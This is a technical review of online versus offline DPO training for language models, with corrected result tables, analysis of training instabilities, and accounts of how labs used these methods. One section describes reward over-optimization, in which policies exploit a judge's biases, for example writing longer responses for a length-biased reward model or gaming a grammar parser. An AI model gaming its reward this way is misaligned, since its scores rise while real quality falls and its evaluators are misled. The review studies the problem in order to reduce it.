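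On chat, the group used 1,000 prompts and trained for 1,500 updates. They measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and scores on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, with two versions of GPT-4 as evaluators. Two column headings in the paper's table of chat results appear to be swapped. The scores under AlpacaEval with GPT-4o have the uneven confidence intervals that the paper uses for Arena-Hard, and the scores in the next column match the AlpacaEval results with GPT-4o in the paper's table on mixed rewards. The table below corrects the headings.

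| | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=5$ | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

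The swap also affects the paper's text, which says that online DPO scored 56.6% higher than offline DPO on AlpacaEval and 45.6% higher on Arena-Hard. With the columns corrected, the figures are about 58% and 44%, so the conclusion is the same. Online DPO beat GRPO in the first three columns and lost in the fourth.

The chat comparison is better evidence for the benefit of fresh responses than Guo and colleagues' experiments, which also changed the judge. Its offline and online DPO runs used the same starting model, reward model and optimizer settings, and both kept the reference policy frozen. The math comparison isolates the effect of fresh responses less well because the group updated the reference policy in the online and semi-online runs but not in the offline one.

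Semi-online training should save time because the policy can generate the responses for many updates in parallel, but Lanchantin and colleagues don't report how much time it saved them. With their settings, chat training was too unstable when they refreshed the generating policy only every 100 updates ($s=100$), although the same interval worked well for math. With 32 prompts per update, 100 updates cover the 1,000 chat prompts about three times, so the policy would have trained for about three passes on responses from the same old version of itself.

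### Combining math and chat

Training on only one of the two tasks did little for the other, or harmed it. The group then used online DPO to train on both tasks, either in sequence or with both kinds of prompt mixed in each batch. In a mixed batch, the rule-based check judged the math answers and the reward model judged the chat responses.

| Training | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
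|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Math only | 58.7 | 32.9 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 15.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then math | 54.7 | 30.4 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Math, then chat | 33.3 | 13.2 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 31.7 | 65.6 | 57.1 |
| For comparison, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 67.2 | 46.6 | 43.5 | 56.4 |

Chat training lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 12.4 points. When it followed math training, the policy ended up less accurate than the starting model. This loss is hard to detect from AlpacaEval scores. The policy trained only on chat scored well above the 70-billion-parameter Llama on AlpacaEval but solved about half as many MATH-500 problems.

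Training on both tasks together avoided most of the loss. The resulting model kept nearly all of the gain in math and scored slightly higher on both chat tests than the model trained only on chat. The group used 100,000 math prompts and 50,000 chat prompts because the trainer skips about half of the math prompts. Bay and Yearick calculated a similar rate for Big-Math.

Training on chat and then math gave better chat scores than mixing the two, but the model scored 2.6 points lower on MATH-500. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that the math stage helped because the chat tests contain some math and code questions. The effect of math training is less clear when it came first. The second stage of that run used 100,000 chat prompts, compared with 1,000 in the chat-only run, so the higher AlpacaEval score could come from more chat data.

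### Sudden divergence and Adam's epsilon

DPO training often went well for a while and then suddenly diverged. Lanchantin and colleagues found that changing a small constant in the Adam optimizer made this less common. Adam moves each parameter by the learning rate times

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon},$$

where $m$ is a running average of the gradient and $v$ a running average of its square. The constant $\epsilon$ is there mainly to prevent division by zero. This $\epsilon$ has nothing to do with the clipping limit in GRPO.

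Adam makes updates of similar size whether gradients are large or small. If a parameter's gradient stays near 0.01, each update is close to the full learning rate. With the usual $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, the update is still 99% of the learning rate when the gradient stays near 0.000001. A gradient that small may be mostly noise, but it moves the parameter almost as far as a large one would. Raising $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$ shrinks the update for the small gradient to about 1% of the learning rate and leaves the update for the large gradient nearly unchanged.

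The group set $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$ for math and $10^{-5}$ for mixed training. For chat they kept it at $10^{-8}$ but limited the gradient's size more tightly. A larger $\epsilon$ slows learning, but they say a higher learning rate or a looser gradient limit can offset this. Their explanation in terms of noisy gradients is a guess. The remedy made divergence less frequent but did not rule it out.

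### Length collapse and the refreshed reference

In math training with a frozen reference policy, responses sometimes became extremely short and less accurate. Faster training made this more likely. Refreshing the reference policy at the same time as the generating model made the runs more stable, and response length then rose gradually.

Early in training, the policy's short responses were more likely to be correct than its long ones, so they were chosen more often and the policy could learn to favor shortness itself. The group suspects that the distribution of response lengths, with one peak at very short and another at very long, contributed to the collapse.

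They don't explain why refreshing the reference helps, but the DPO gradient suggests a reason. As the policy moves away from a frozen reference, the log-ratio of its own responses is positive on average and grows with length. Suppose it averages 0.02 per token. A 1,000-token response then has a log-ratio of 20 and a 200-token response has 4. With $\beta=0.1$, their implicit rewards are 2.0 and 0.4, regardless of which response is correct. DPO gives more weight to pairs that the implicit rewards rank wrongly, so this pair gets a weight of 0.83 if the short response is correct and 0.17 if the long one is. Pairs that favor short answers therefore get about five times as much weight. Refreshing the reference resets the log-ratios to zero and removes this bias.

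This account also fits the chat runs, where the group never refreshed the reference policy but used $\beta=0.01$. At that $\beta$, the same log-ratios would give weights of 0.54 and 0.46, so the bias would hardly matter.

Refreshing the reference at every update also means that the policy and the reference policy are the same when the trainer computes the gradient, so every pair has weight one half. The KL penalty has no effect, because its gradient is zero when the two policies are equal, and $\beta$ only scales the update. Online DPO on math then does almost the same thing as two-response GRPO without clipping, except that it chooses its pair from a larger group, so very different results would have been surprising.

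### Keeping the reference near the generating policy

In *BPO*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) had proposed refreshing the reference policy for a different reason. They argue that a policy should stay close to the model that generated its training responses, since those responses are most informative about that model's behavior. A frozen reference keeps the policy near a model that no longer generates the training responses. Their method uses the generating policy as the reference and replaces it in both roles at the same time.

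They trained Gemma 2B on Reddit summaries and on the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of Anthropic's dialogue data. A small reward model labelled the pairs. The table gives win rates against the datasets' reference texts, averaged over the three tasks and three training runs.

| Loss | Offline | Online, frozen reference | Online, refreshed reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77.2 | 88.3 | 93.6 |
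| IPO | 80.1 | 90.9 | 93.7 |
| SLiC | 82.6 | 89.3 | 92.8 |

The last column is nearly the same for all three losses, as expected from their gradients. When the reference is refreshed at every step, the log-ratio gap is always zero, so DPO, IPO and SLiC all push the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down with a constant weight. The choice of loss then affects only the size of the update, which Adam largely cancels.

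Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement to constraining the policy around the right model. To rule out that the refreshed reference was simply a better model, they also ran online DPO with a frozen reference of much higher quality, and it still did worse than their method. But refreshing the reference at every update leaves no active constraint, so the gain could come from removing the pull toward a fixed policy. How much of the gain is real is also hard to know, because they used the same reward model to label the training pairs and calculate the win rates. A policy with no KL penalty should score higher with that reward model, whether or not its responses are better.

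Runs with only two rounds of labelling test the idea more directly, because they keep each reference policy for half of training, which is 300 updates on summaries and 75 on helpfulness. With the same total number of labelled pairs, moving from offline DPO's single round to two rounds raised the win rate from 72.0% to 80.2% on summaries and from 82.2% to 89.1% on helpfulness. This comparison changes both the responses and the reference, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Fully online DPO with a frozen reference scored 77.2% on summaries and 90.6% on helpfulness. Two rounds of labelling are also practical with human raters.

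Refreshing the reference at every step made training less stable in these experiments. The group trained LoRA weights, small sets of added parameters that leave the original model unchanged. With one set, the policy deteriorated within about 40 updates. Training five sets and averaging them for generation prevented this, but using a slowly moving average of the policy as the reference did not.

In the math runs, by contrast, refreshing the reference prevented collapse, so the two cases may have different causes. A frozen reference could have favored short answers in math, while in the Gemma runs it restrained a policy that was training at a much higher learning rate, and refreshing it removed that restraint. Neither group tried the other's remedy. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the DPO loss has a single best policy when the sampling probabilities and the reference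 are fixed, but unlike with IPO, there is generally no explicit formula for that policy. This makes it much harder to predict from theory what happens when the sampling policy and the reference keep changing.

### Entropy collapse

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. With two possible tokens, it is 0.69 if they are equally likely and 0.06 if one has a probability of 99%. During math training, Lanchantin and colleagues saw the average entropy fall sharply with online DPO, semi-online DPO and GRPO, even when response length was stable. It didn't fall in the offline run, but they measured that run's entropy on responses from the starting model, so they may have missed a decline in the model being trained.

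Low entropy can slow an online method because the policy no longer produces responses that differ enough to compare. If all eight answers to a problem are nearly identical, they are usually all correct or all incorrect, and the trainer skips the problem. Further training can't easily recover an approach that the policy has stopped sampling.

The group tried to prevent the collapse by adding an entropy reward to the objective at four different strengths, but none reliably solved the problem, which the group leaves to future work. Entropy fell less in chat training than in math training. The group suggests that the reward model's graded scores and the more gradual improvement in chat may be part of the reason. The frozen reference can't fully explain the difference, because math runs were still more likely to collapse when both tasks used one.

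### Other changes to the loss

Some earlier work adds a likelihood term to the DPO loss to raise the probability of the chosen response, which often falls in offline training. The term brought no benefit in online and semi-online math training because the probability of the chosen responses hadn't fallen much. Dividing the term by response length could cause harm, because it gives each token of a short response more weight. GRPO's division by length was also less stable in these experiments, so it was left out.

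The group also tried to use more of the responses that online DPO throws away. Their all-pairs loss, GroupDPO, compares every correct answer with every incorrect one and averages the DPO losses. With three correct answers and five incorrect ones, there are 15 pairs instead of one. GroupDPO didn't noticeably improve performance, and neither did adding the GRPO loss to it. When every pair has the same weight, averaging all 15 gives the same expected update as picking one at random, with less noise. A batch of 64 prompts already averages out much of that noise. The result agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that two responses do almost as well as sixteen.

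### Longer responses under a reward model

Responses grew longer during chat training because the policy learned to exploit the reward model's bias toward longer responses. The group lists three remedies: a less biased reward model, a length penalty in the loss, and choosing the final version of the policy by a length-adjusted reward. They used the last because it was the simplest.

This helps the researchers avoid picking a version that scores well mainly because its responses are long, but the policy can still write longer responses during training. They report that the selected versions did well on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which also correct for length or style, but they accept that the policy may still exploit the reward model to some extent.

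### Rankings at other model sizes

Lanchantin and colleagues trained a single model, so their results don't show whether online DPO and GRPO remain equally good at other sizes. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared training methods on four sizes of Qwen 2.5 and found that their ranking changed with model size. The DPO and SimPO runs in the main comparison were offline. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, which also supplied the training problems.

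| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| Offline DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run | not run |

SimPO was the worst of these methods at the three smaller sizes and the best at 7 billion parameters. GRPO beat offline DPO by 8.9 points at 1.5 billion parameters but was slightly behind at 0.5 billion. Li suggests that the larger model solved enough problems to learn from its own correct answers. GRPO's advantage didn't carry over to the harder MATH benchmark, where all five methods tested at 1.5 billion parameters scored within 0.54 points of one another.

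Much of the reversal at 7 billion parameters comes from how the models format their answers. The main scoring method requires a particular format. The 3-billion-parameter starting model scores 10.7% under that method and 62.9% under a more flexible one. At 7 billion parameters, flexible scoring lowers SimPO's accuracy by 4.9 points and raises supervised fine-tuning's by 3.9. Both then score between 80% and 81%, and the 9.4-point difference almost disappears.

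A software error also made supposedly independent runs use the same data order. Li fixed it and repeated runs at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but not at 7 billion. The rankings held in the repeated runs. The implementation of GRPO mattered more than the choice between GRPO and DPO. At 1.5 billion parameters, two GRPO variants that handle the probability ratios differently scored 39.6% and 5.2%, compared with 58.0% for the standard version.

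Li's comparison of GRPO and DPO doesn't really test Wu and colleagues' claim that the two methods are equivalent, because GRPO trained on fresh responses and DPO on stored ones. Li nevertheless presents GRPO's lead as partly contradicting the claim. A separate test of 20 DPO variants includes one labelled online DPO, which scored 48.4% against 49.8% for ordinary DPO. That test was designed to compare losses, so it is weak evidence about fresh responses. A fair test would run online DPO and GRPO at several model sizes, with the same check and the same number of responses, and score the answers in a way that doesn't depend on their format.

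## When the policy exploits the judge, 2024 to 2026

In online DPO, the judge's mistakes affect what the policy writes next. In chat runs by Lanchantin and colleagues, for example, responses grew longer under a reward model biased toward length. The general problem is over-optimization, in which the judge's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. In tests from 2024, online DPO with an imperfect judge still did better than offline DPO. Two papers from 2026 report the opposite and attribute it to exploitation of the judge, though neither shows that this was the cause.

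### How errors build up

Suppose the judge's score for a response is its true quality plus an error. Random errors mislabel pairs in both directions, which weakens the average update without changing its direction much. Errors that depend on a feature of the response, such as its length or a confident tone, are more harmful.

Some of the policy's samples will have more of that feature than others. The judge scores these too high, so they become the chosen response more often than they should. The update makes them and similar responses more likely, so the next batch contains more of the feature, and the process repeats. Pairing the best of several responses with the worst speeds this up, because a top score is more likely to include a large error in the response's favor.

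With a fixed dataset, the judge makes its errors once, before training. Several passes over the data can reinforce a wrong label, but the judge scores no new responses, so the policy can't find new errors.

As an invented example, let $L$ be a response's length in hundreds of words. True quality is $-(L-2)^2$, which is highest at 200 words. The judge adds a bonus of $2L$ for length, so its score is highest at 300 words.

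| Length in words | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1 | 1 |
| 150 | −0.25 | 2.75 |
| 200 | 0 | 4 |
| 250 | −0.25 | 4.75 |
| 300 | −1 | 5 |

The policy's responses start at about 100 words. The formulas imply that the judge mislabels a pair only if the average length of its two responses is between 200 and 300 words. At first, therefore, the longer response in every pair is better and the judge picks it, so checking the judge on the starting policy's responses would have shown perfect accuracy. As responses grow from 200 to 300 words, nearly every label is wrong, and once they settle around 300, about half are wrong. The judge's score rises throughout, but quality ends where it started.

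In this example, a fixed dataset of responses from the starting policy would contain no wrong labels. Offline DPO could still overshoot, as it did with section headings in Geng and colleagues' experiment. With fresh pairs, the judge would at least reject responses much longer than 300 words.

A KL penalty also limits the drift. Suppose the reference policy's response lengths follow a bell curve around 100 words with a standard deviation of 20. The policy with the highest average score after the KL penalty then averages 200 words at $\beta=0.08$ and 260 words at $\beta=0.02$. The first value happens to be ideal, but finding it requires a measure of quality other than the judge.

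### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect before DPO existed, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, a setup that Tang and colleagues and Noukhovitch and colleagues later used. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against the smaller models, either by training a policy with PPO or by sampling $n$ responses and keeping the highest-scoring one.

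The gold score first rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves fit

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the reward model. The group chose the first formula from data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$.

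The PPO formula implies that the gold score returns to its starting level when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak, whatever the constants. The curve is flat near the peak, so stopping at half the ideal KL divergence keeps 95% of the possible gain, and stopping at twice the ideal keeps 92%.

Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but it exploited the reward model about as much, and its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues also show that if quality and error are independent and both follow bell curves, the gold score should keep rising with the judge's score, only more slowly. The observed fall therefore needs another explanation,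 such as errors that depend on what the policy writes.

Offline DPO has no separate judge to exploit, but its results can also improve and then get worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on a fixed dataset of Reddit summaries. They tried seven values of $\beta$ with each of the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with the dataset's own. Win rates rose with KL divergence from the reference up to a point and then fell. At 6.9 billion parameters, most weakly regularized runs did best within the first quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as the divergence kept growing.

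The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest and began to over-optimize almost immediately. IPO over-optimized less than the other losses, and hardly at all at 6.9 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues' PPO formula also fitted these win rates, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the formula's fit doesn't show that the same process is involved. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the loss constrains the policy, the same weakness that causes DPO's coverage problem.

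Keeping the data fixed therefore doesn't prevent over-optimization, as Tang and colleagues' offline runs also showed.

### Retraining the judge during a run

In May 2024, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *D2PO*, measured how a judge's accuracy changes as the policy trains. They used four artificial tasks for which a program or a pair of language models can compute the true reward:

- using as many different nouns as possible in 50 tokens;
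- including as many words as possible from a list of 30;
- writing text that a larger language model finds much more probable than a smaller one does;
- solving arithmetic expressions one step at a time.

The policies had 125 million parameters, or 1.3 billion for arithmetic. For the first comparison, each method started with 50,000 preference pairs labelled with the true reward. Offline DPO trained on the pairs directly, while PPO and online DPO used a fixed reward model trained on the same pairs. The table gives the final true reward.

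| | Nouns | Word list | Likelihood gap | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 12 | 6.9 | 0.08 | −17.1 |
| PPO, fixed judge | 24.9 | 6.7 | −0.20 | −13.2 |
| Online DPO, fixed judge | 33.2 | 7.8 | 0.22 | −3.5 |

Online DPO did best on all four tasks, even though on most of them its judge, a reward model, agreed with the true reward less and less often as training went on. At some points its accuracy on pairs from the current policy was about 50%, no better than guessing. A fixed judge that labels accurately early in a run can thus become useless later in it.

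The group's own method, D2PO, keeps the judge, a reward model, up to date by periodically retraining it on new true labels for a small number of the policy's latest pairs. By default, D2PO chooses the pairs whose two responses have the closest reward-model scores, though random pairs worked about as well. The retrained model then labels a much larger number of fresh pairs for DPO. On the word-list task, for example, D2PO started with 1,600 true labels and added 4,000 during training, while the reward model labelled 64,000 pairs.

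With the same total number of true labels, D2PO did much better than offline DPO and online DPO with a fixed judge. Its judge stayed more accurate than chance throughout, and sometimes improved. Collecting new labels on current responses during training also worked better than using a fixed judge trained on 50,000 older pairs.

Online DPO trained only on true labels, with no reward model, is a harder baseline for D2PO to beat. D2PO reached a higher reward on the word-list and likelihood tasks and reached the maximum sooner on nouns, but had no clear advantage on arithmetic. On the word-list task, D2PO reportedly needed 100 new labels to reach a reward that took 300 with true labels alone. The reported reward is about 35, which exceeds the task's stated maximum of 30, so the figure may belong to another task.

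Results on ordinary chat were less clear. D2PO improved a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model more than the alternatives did with up to 500 new labels, when GPT-4's scores served as the true reward. But the models showed no consistent pattern on AlpacaEval 2.0. Singhal and colleagues suggest that their reward differed from what AlpacaEval measures. If so, better labels helped optimize the policy for the chosen reward without necessarily making it a better chatbot.

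They also tried using the policy's own implicit reward as the judge. This failed to converge on nouns and arithmetic, and it did poorly on the word list. It was the best option on the likelihood task, perhaps because the true reward there is a difference between two models' log-probabilities, like DPO's implicit reward. The group suspects that a policy trained on its own noisy labels becomes a worse judge, and that a separate reward model avoids this because it learns only from true labels.

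### Two cases against online training

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) compared online and offline DPO while extending preference training to languages other than English. Their policy was EuroLLM-9B, and the judge was a reward model trained on English preferences. For the offline run, the starting policy wrote 64 responses to each prompt. The chosen response was the one with the highest score, and the rejected response was one that scored about two standard deviations below the average. On seven Danish tests, offline DPO was about 0.6 points above the starting model after 200 steps and stayed there. Online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model and varied more.

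Zhang and colleagues blame a feedback loop, in which the policy trains against live scores on its own changing responses and amplifies the reward model's biases, but they report no test of this explanation. Plotting the judge's average score during the online run would be a simple check. A rising score with flat test results would fit exploitation, while a flat score would mean that the policy was learning little from the judge. The online run also sampled only 16 responses per prompt, which makes pairs with a wide score gap harder to find. They call the result suggestive because it comes from one language and a reduced number of samples.

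They also say their result matches Pan and colleagues' theorem about online DPO, but the theorem doesn't cover this case because the policy wrote the chosen responses itself.

*SAGA* (Fakharzadehjahromy, Wiman and colleagues, August 2026) gives more direct evidence. The method trains models to write grammatical Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic, and its judge is a parser, a program that analyses sentence structure. The Icelandic parser rejects many errors of case and agreement. SAGA is an offline method that samples up to 16 continuations of a sentence fragment, pairs the best with a poor one, discards pairs with a small score gap and trains on the rest with DPO. A further pass repeats this with the trained model.

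One of the baselines is score-conditioned DPO ("sDPO"). It is a form of online DPO because it samples and scores new continuations at every training step. But it also weights the loss on each pair by the chosen response's score, so the results don't apply directly to the standard method. The table shows how often Icelandic continuations contained a valid sentence according to the parser used in training and according to Stanza, a parser not used in the reward.

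| | Training parser | Separate parser |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, 1.3 billion parameters | 70.4% | 75.8% |
| DPO on clean and corrupted sentences | 59.7% | 76.5% |
| GRPO | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| sDPO | 82.7% | 71.8% |
| SAGA, first pass | 88.7% | 80.3% |
| SAGA, second pass | 85.4% | 72.0% |

With sDPO, the success rate rose by 12.3 points on the training parser and fell by 4 points on the separate parser. Exploitation would produce this pattern, but with 400 test continuations the fall is only about 1.3 standard errors, if the samples are independent. GRPO's one-point fall amounts to four continuations. Native speakers could have settled whether the policies exploited the training parser, but they compared only SAGA with the starting model, and preferred SAGA's Icelandic in 80% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

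The second SAGA pass weakens the case against online training in particular. Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues count an Icelandic model as exploiting the reward if its result rises on the training parser but falls below the starting model's on the separate parser. The second pass meets both conditions, though the paper doesn't mark it as exploitation, and its result on the separate parser is nearly the same as sDPO's. Further training against the same parser may therefore be the problem, whether the pairs change at every step or once per pass. The group also used the separate parser to help choose SAGA's settings and number of passes for Icelandic, which gives SAGA an advantage on that measure.

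In Danish, sDPO improved on both parsers, from 80.0% to 85.0% on the training parser and from 86.5% to 88.0% on the separate one. The paper doesn't comment on this improvement. SAGA did far better, reaching 100% and 99.5% after four passes.

The paper also reports that with a smaller Icelandic model, GRPO and sDPO reached a reward of about 0.67 in training but only 0.61 to 0.62 on held-out prompts. It describes this gap as a sign of over-optimization. If the same parser scored both, the gap more likely shows that some of the improvement didn't carry over to new prompts. A policy that had learned a general way to exploit the parser should score high on new prompts too.

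In both papers, the successful offline method trains on the policy's own responses. So the results favor generating pairs once, or in a few rounds, over doing so at every step, but they don't favor using old pairs from other models. In Icelandic, DPO on clean and corrupted sentences did much worse than SAGA.

### What reduces exploitation

Retraining the judge has the clearest support, because Singhal and colleagues measured both the loss of accuracy and its recovery. But it requires a continuing supply of trustworthy labels, which online DPO with an automated judge was meant to avoid. Relabelling with a prompted language model is cheaper, but the new judge learns that model's errors. Retraining also helps only if the new pairs reveal the mistake, and in the length example, pairs labelled while responses averaged 100 words would not have revealed it.

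Using several judges can help if their errors differ. If a second judge in the length example scored true quality exactly, averaging the two scores would move the best-scoring length from 300 to 250 words and reduce the quality loss from 1 to 0.25. If the second judge had the same length bonus as the first, the best-scoring length would stay at 300 words.

SAGA's reward combines a parser's result with a measure of vocabulary diversity. In Danish, removing the diversity measure barely changed the training parser's acceptance rate, which fell from 99.5% to 98.5%. But the gap between that rate and a separate parser's quality score grew from 0.10 to 0.22, and the model became much worse at predicting ordinary Danish text. The diversity measure blocks one known way of exploiting the parser, and other weaknesses would need their own measures.

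Image models show the same problem with a single reward. In *SAIL*, He, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 for one round with a judge that scores only how attractive an image is. That score rose from 5.42 to 5.53, while HPSv2, a predictor of human preferences that also reflects how well an image matches its prompt, fell very slightly, from 26.38 to 26.35. Ranking images by the model's own implicit reward instead raised both scores, to 5.46 and 26.49. The paper calls training with the attractiveness judge online DPO, but a single round is closer to iterative DPO.

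He and colleagues also mix some of their original human-labelled pairs into every round of self-labelled ones. Without the human-labelled pairs, the second round produced similar images from different random seeds, and the implicit reward became inflated. However, these pairs can't correct errors on new kinds of images.

Length control is easy to add but addresses only one bias. Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to the offline DPO loss at 2.8 billion parameters. The penalty changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but the policy still over-optimized, perhaps more than without it. Changing a prompted judge's instructions, as Guo and colleagues did, can likewise correct a bias that someone has noticed.

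Stopping early limits how far the policy can exploit any bias in the judge, known or unknown. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early. It ended the rise in KL divergence sooner, but didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Knowing when to stop training is difficult. SAGA kept improving for four passes in Danish but got worse after one in Icelandic, so a fixed number of passes would have been wrong for one of them. The judge's score can't show when to stop if it rises throughout training. Singhal and colleagues found that their judge's score was a good guide for choosing a checkpoint, a saved version of the policy, but they were retraining that judge on true labels. With a fixed judge, the choice needs a separate evaluator that shares as few of the judge's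 errors as possible. This evaluator can be slow or expensive, such as a small panel of people, because it has to score only a few checkpoints. The checkpoints have to start early, since some of Rafailov and colleagues' runs peaked within the first quarter of a pass.

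## Use in released models, 2024 to 2026

In 2024, developers of released models mostly ran DPO in a few rounds, on pairs that came at least partly from a recent version of their own model. For Apertus 1.5, a family of open models from October 2026, the developers instead trained on newly judged responses at every update. They describe in detail what this required and what it changed.

### Rounds and trials in 2024

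Meta put Llama 3 through six rounds of post-training, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (July 2024). In each round, people compared responses from recent versions of the model. Meta then fine-tuned the model and ran DPO, mainly on the latest comparisons. This is iterative DPO with human judges, who could not have judged a new batch of responses at every update. Meta also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and gave better results, especially on instruction following.

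Alibaba's *Qwen2 Technical Report*, from the same month, describes offline DPO on a fixed dataset followed by an online stage. In the online stage, the team sampled several responses to each prompt from the current policy, used a reward model to select the best and the worst, and trained on that pair with DPO. The report calls each cycle an episode but doesn't give the number of updates per episode, so the method could have been fully online or semi-online. To preserve the model's existing abilities, the team used an optimizer that combines each preference update with the parameter changes from supervised fine-tuning.

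The Allen Institute for AI tried online DPO for Tülu 3 (November 2024) but didn't use it in the release. In a trial aimed at math, with a reward model as the judge, GSM8K accuracy hardly changed and accuracy on the harder MATH benchmark fell. The institute instead trained the released models with offline DPO, partly on the models' own responses, and then with reinforcement learning using rule-based rewards. The reward model may have been the problem in the trial, since Lanchantin and colleagues later made large gains in math using online DPO with a rule-based check.

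### Phi-4's two rounds

After supervised fine-tuning, Microsoft trained Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, with two rounds of DPO, each using a different kind of preference pair (Abdin, Aneja and colleagues, 2024, *Phi-4 Technical Report*).

The first round used pairs that differ in a single token. DPO on full responses adjusts the probability of every token, even though a few tokens often decide whether a solution succeeds. A correct solution can also contain a token that made success less likely, and DPO would reinforce that token with the rest. To find the decisive tokens, the team sampled many completions from different points in a solution and measured how often the completions from each point reached a correct answer. Where one token changed the success rate sharply, they paired a token that raised it with one that lowered it, both following the same text.

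These choices are often not mistakes. In one equation, the model could validly cross-multiply or multiply by each denominator separately, but it succeeded more often when it cross-multiplied. The search used only questions that the model answered correctly 20% to 80% of the time, because decisive tokens are rare in very easy and very hard questions. The round had about 250,000 pairs.

Phi-4's second round of DPO used about 850,000 pairs of full responses, written by GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Phi-4. GPT-4o scored the responses for accuracy, style and detail. The team collected all the pairs before training on them, so the data was partly Phi-4's own but not refreshed during training.

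| | After supervised fine-tuning | Single-token round only | Judged round only | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| MATH | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| Arena-Hard | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |
| DROP, reading comprehension | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 75.5 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |

The judged round helped most on Arena-Hard, which, as Abdin and colleagues point out, is itself scored by a GPT-4 model. It did not improve math results after the single-token round, and the DROP score fell by more than 10 points. The team believes DROP's automatic scoring understates the model's ability.

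### The online stage of Apertus 1.5

*Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes models with 8 and 70 billion parameters from a project led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing center CSCS. Both models went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards before any preference training. The 8-billion-parameter model then received only online DPO, while the larger one received offline DPO followed by online DPO.

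The Apertus team took the prompts from the preference dataset for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The prompts cover chat, code, math, science, safety and precise instructions. The team discarded the dataset's responses and labels, along with prompts that overlapped with its tests or were too long. It used each of the remaining 242,688 prompts once in the online stage.

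| | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts per update | 256 | 512 |
| Responses per prompt | 12 | 8 |
| Updates | 948 | 474 |
| $\beta$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Peak learning rate | $5\times10^{-6}$ | $2.5\times10^{-6}$ |
| Nodes for training | 16 | 128 |
| Nodes for the judge | 8 | 16 |
| Run time | under 12 hours | under 12 hours |

The highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt became the pair. Prompts and responses could each have up to 2,048 tokens. In the 8B run, each update needed 3,072 responses, and the whole run produced about 2.9 million. It finished in under 12 hours, so each cycle of writing, judging and training took less than 46 seconds on average. The judge ran on a third of the nodes in that run but only a ninth at 70B, where the policy needs much more hardware. At 70B, the team used eight responses per prompt instead of twelve to reduce the amount of generation.

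### A smaller judge with a single question

Qwen3-235B judged the responses for the offline pairs, rating each one from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. Each rating is the average of the five possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. For example, probabilities of 60% for 5, 30% for 4 and 10% for 3 give a rating of 4.5. Ties are rare because ratings can be fractional.

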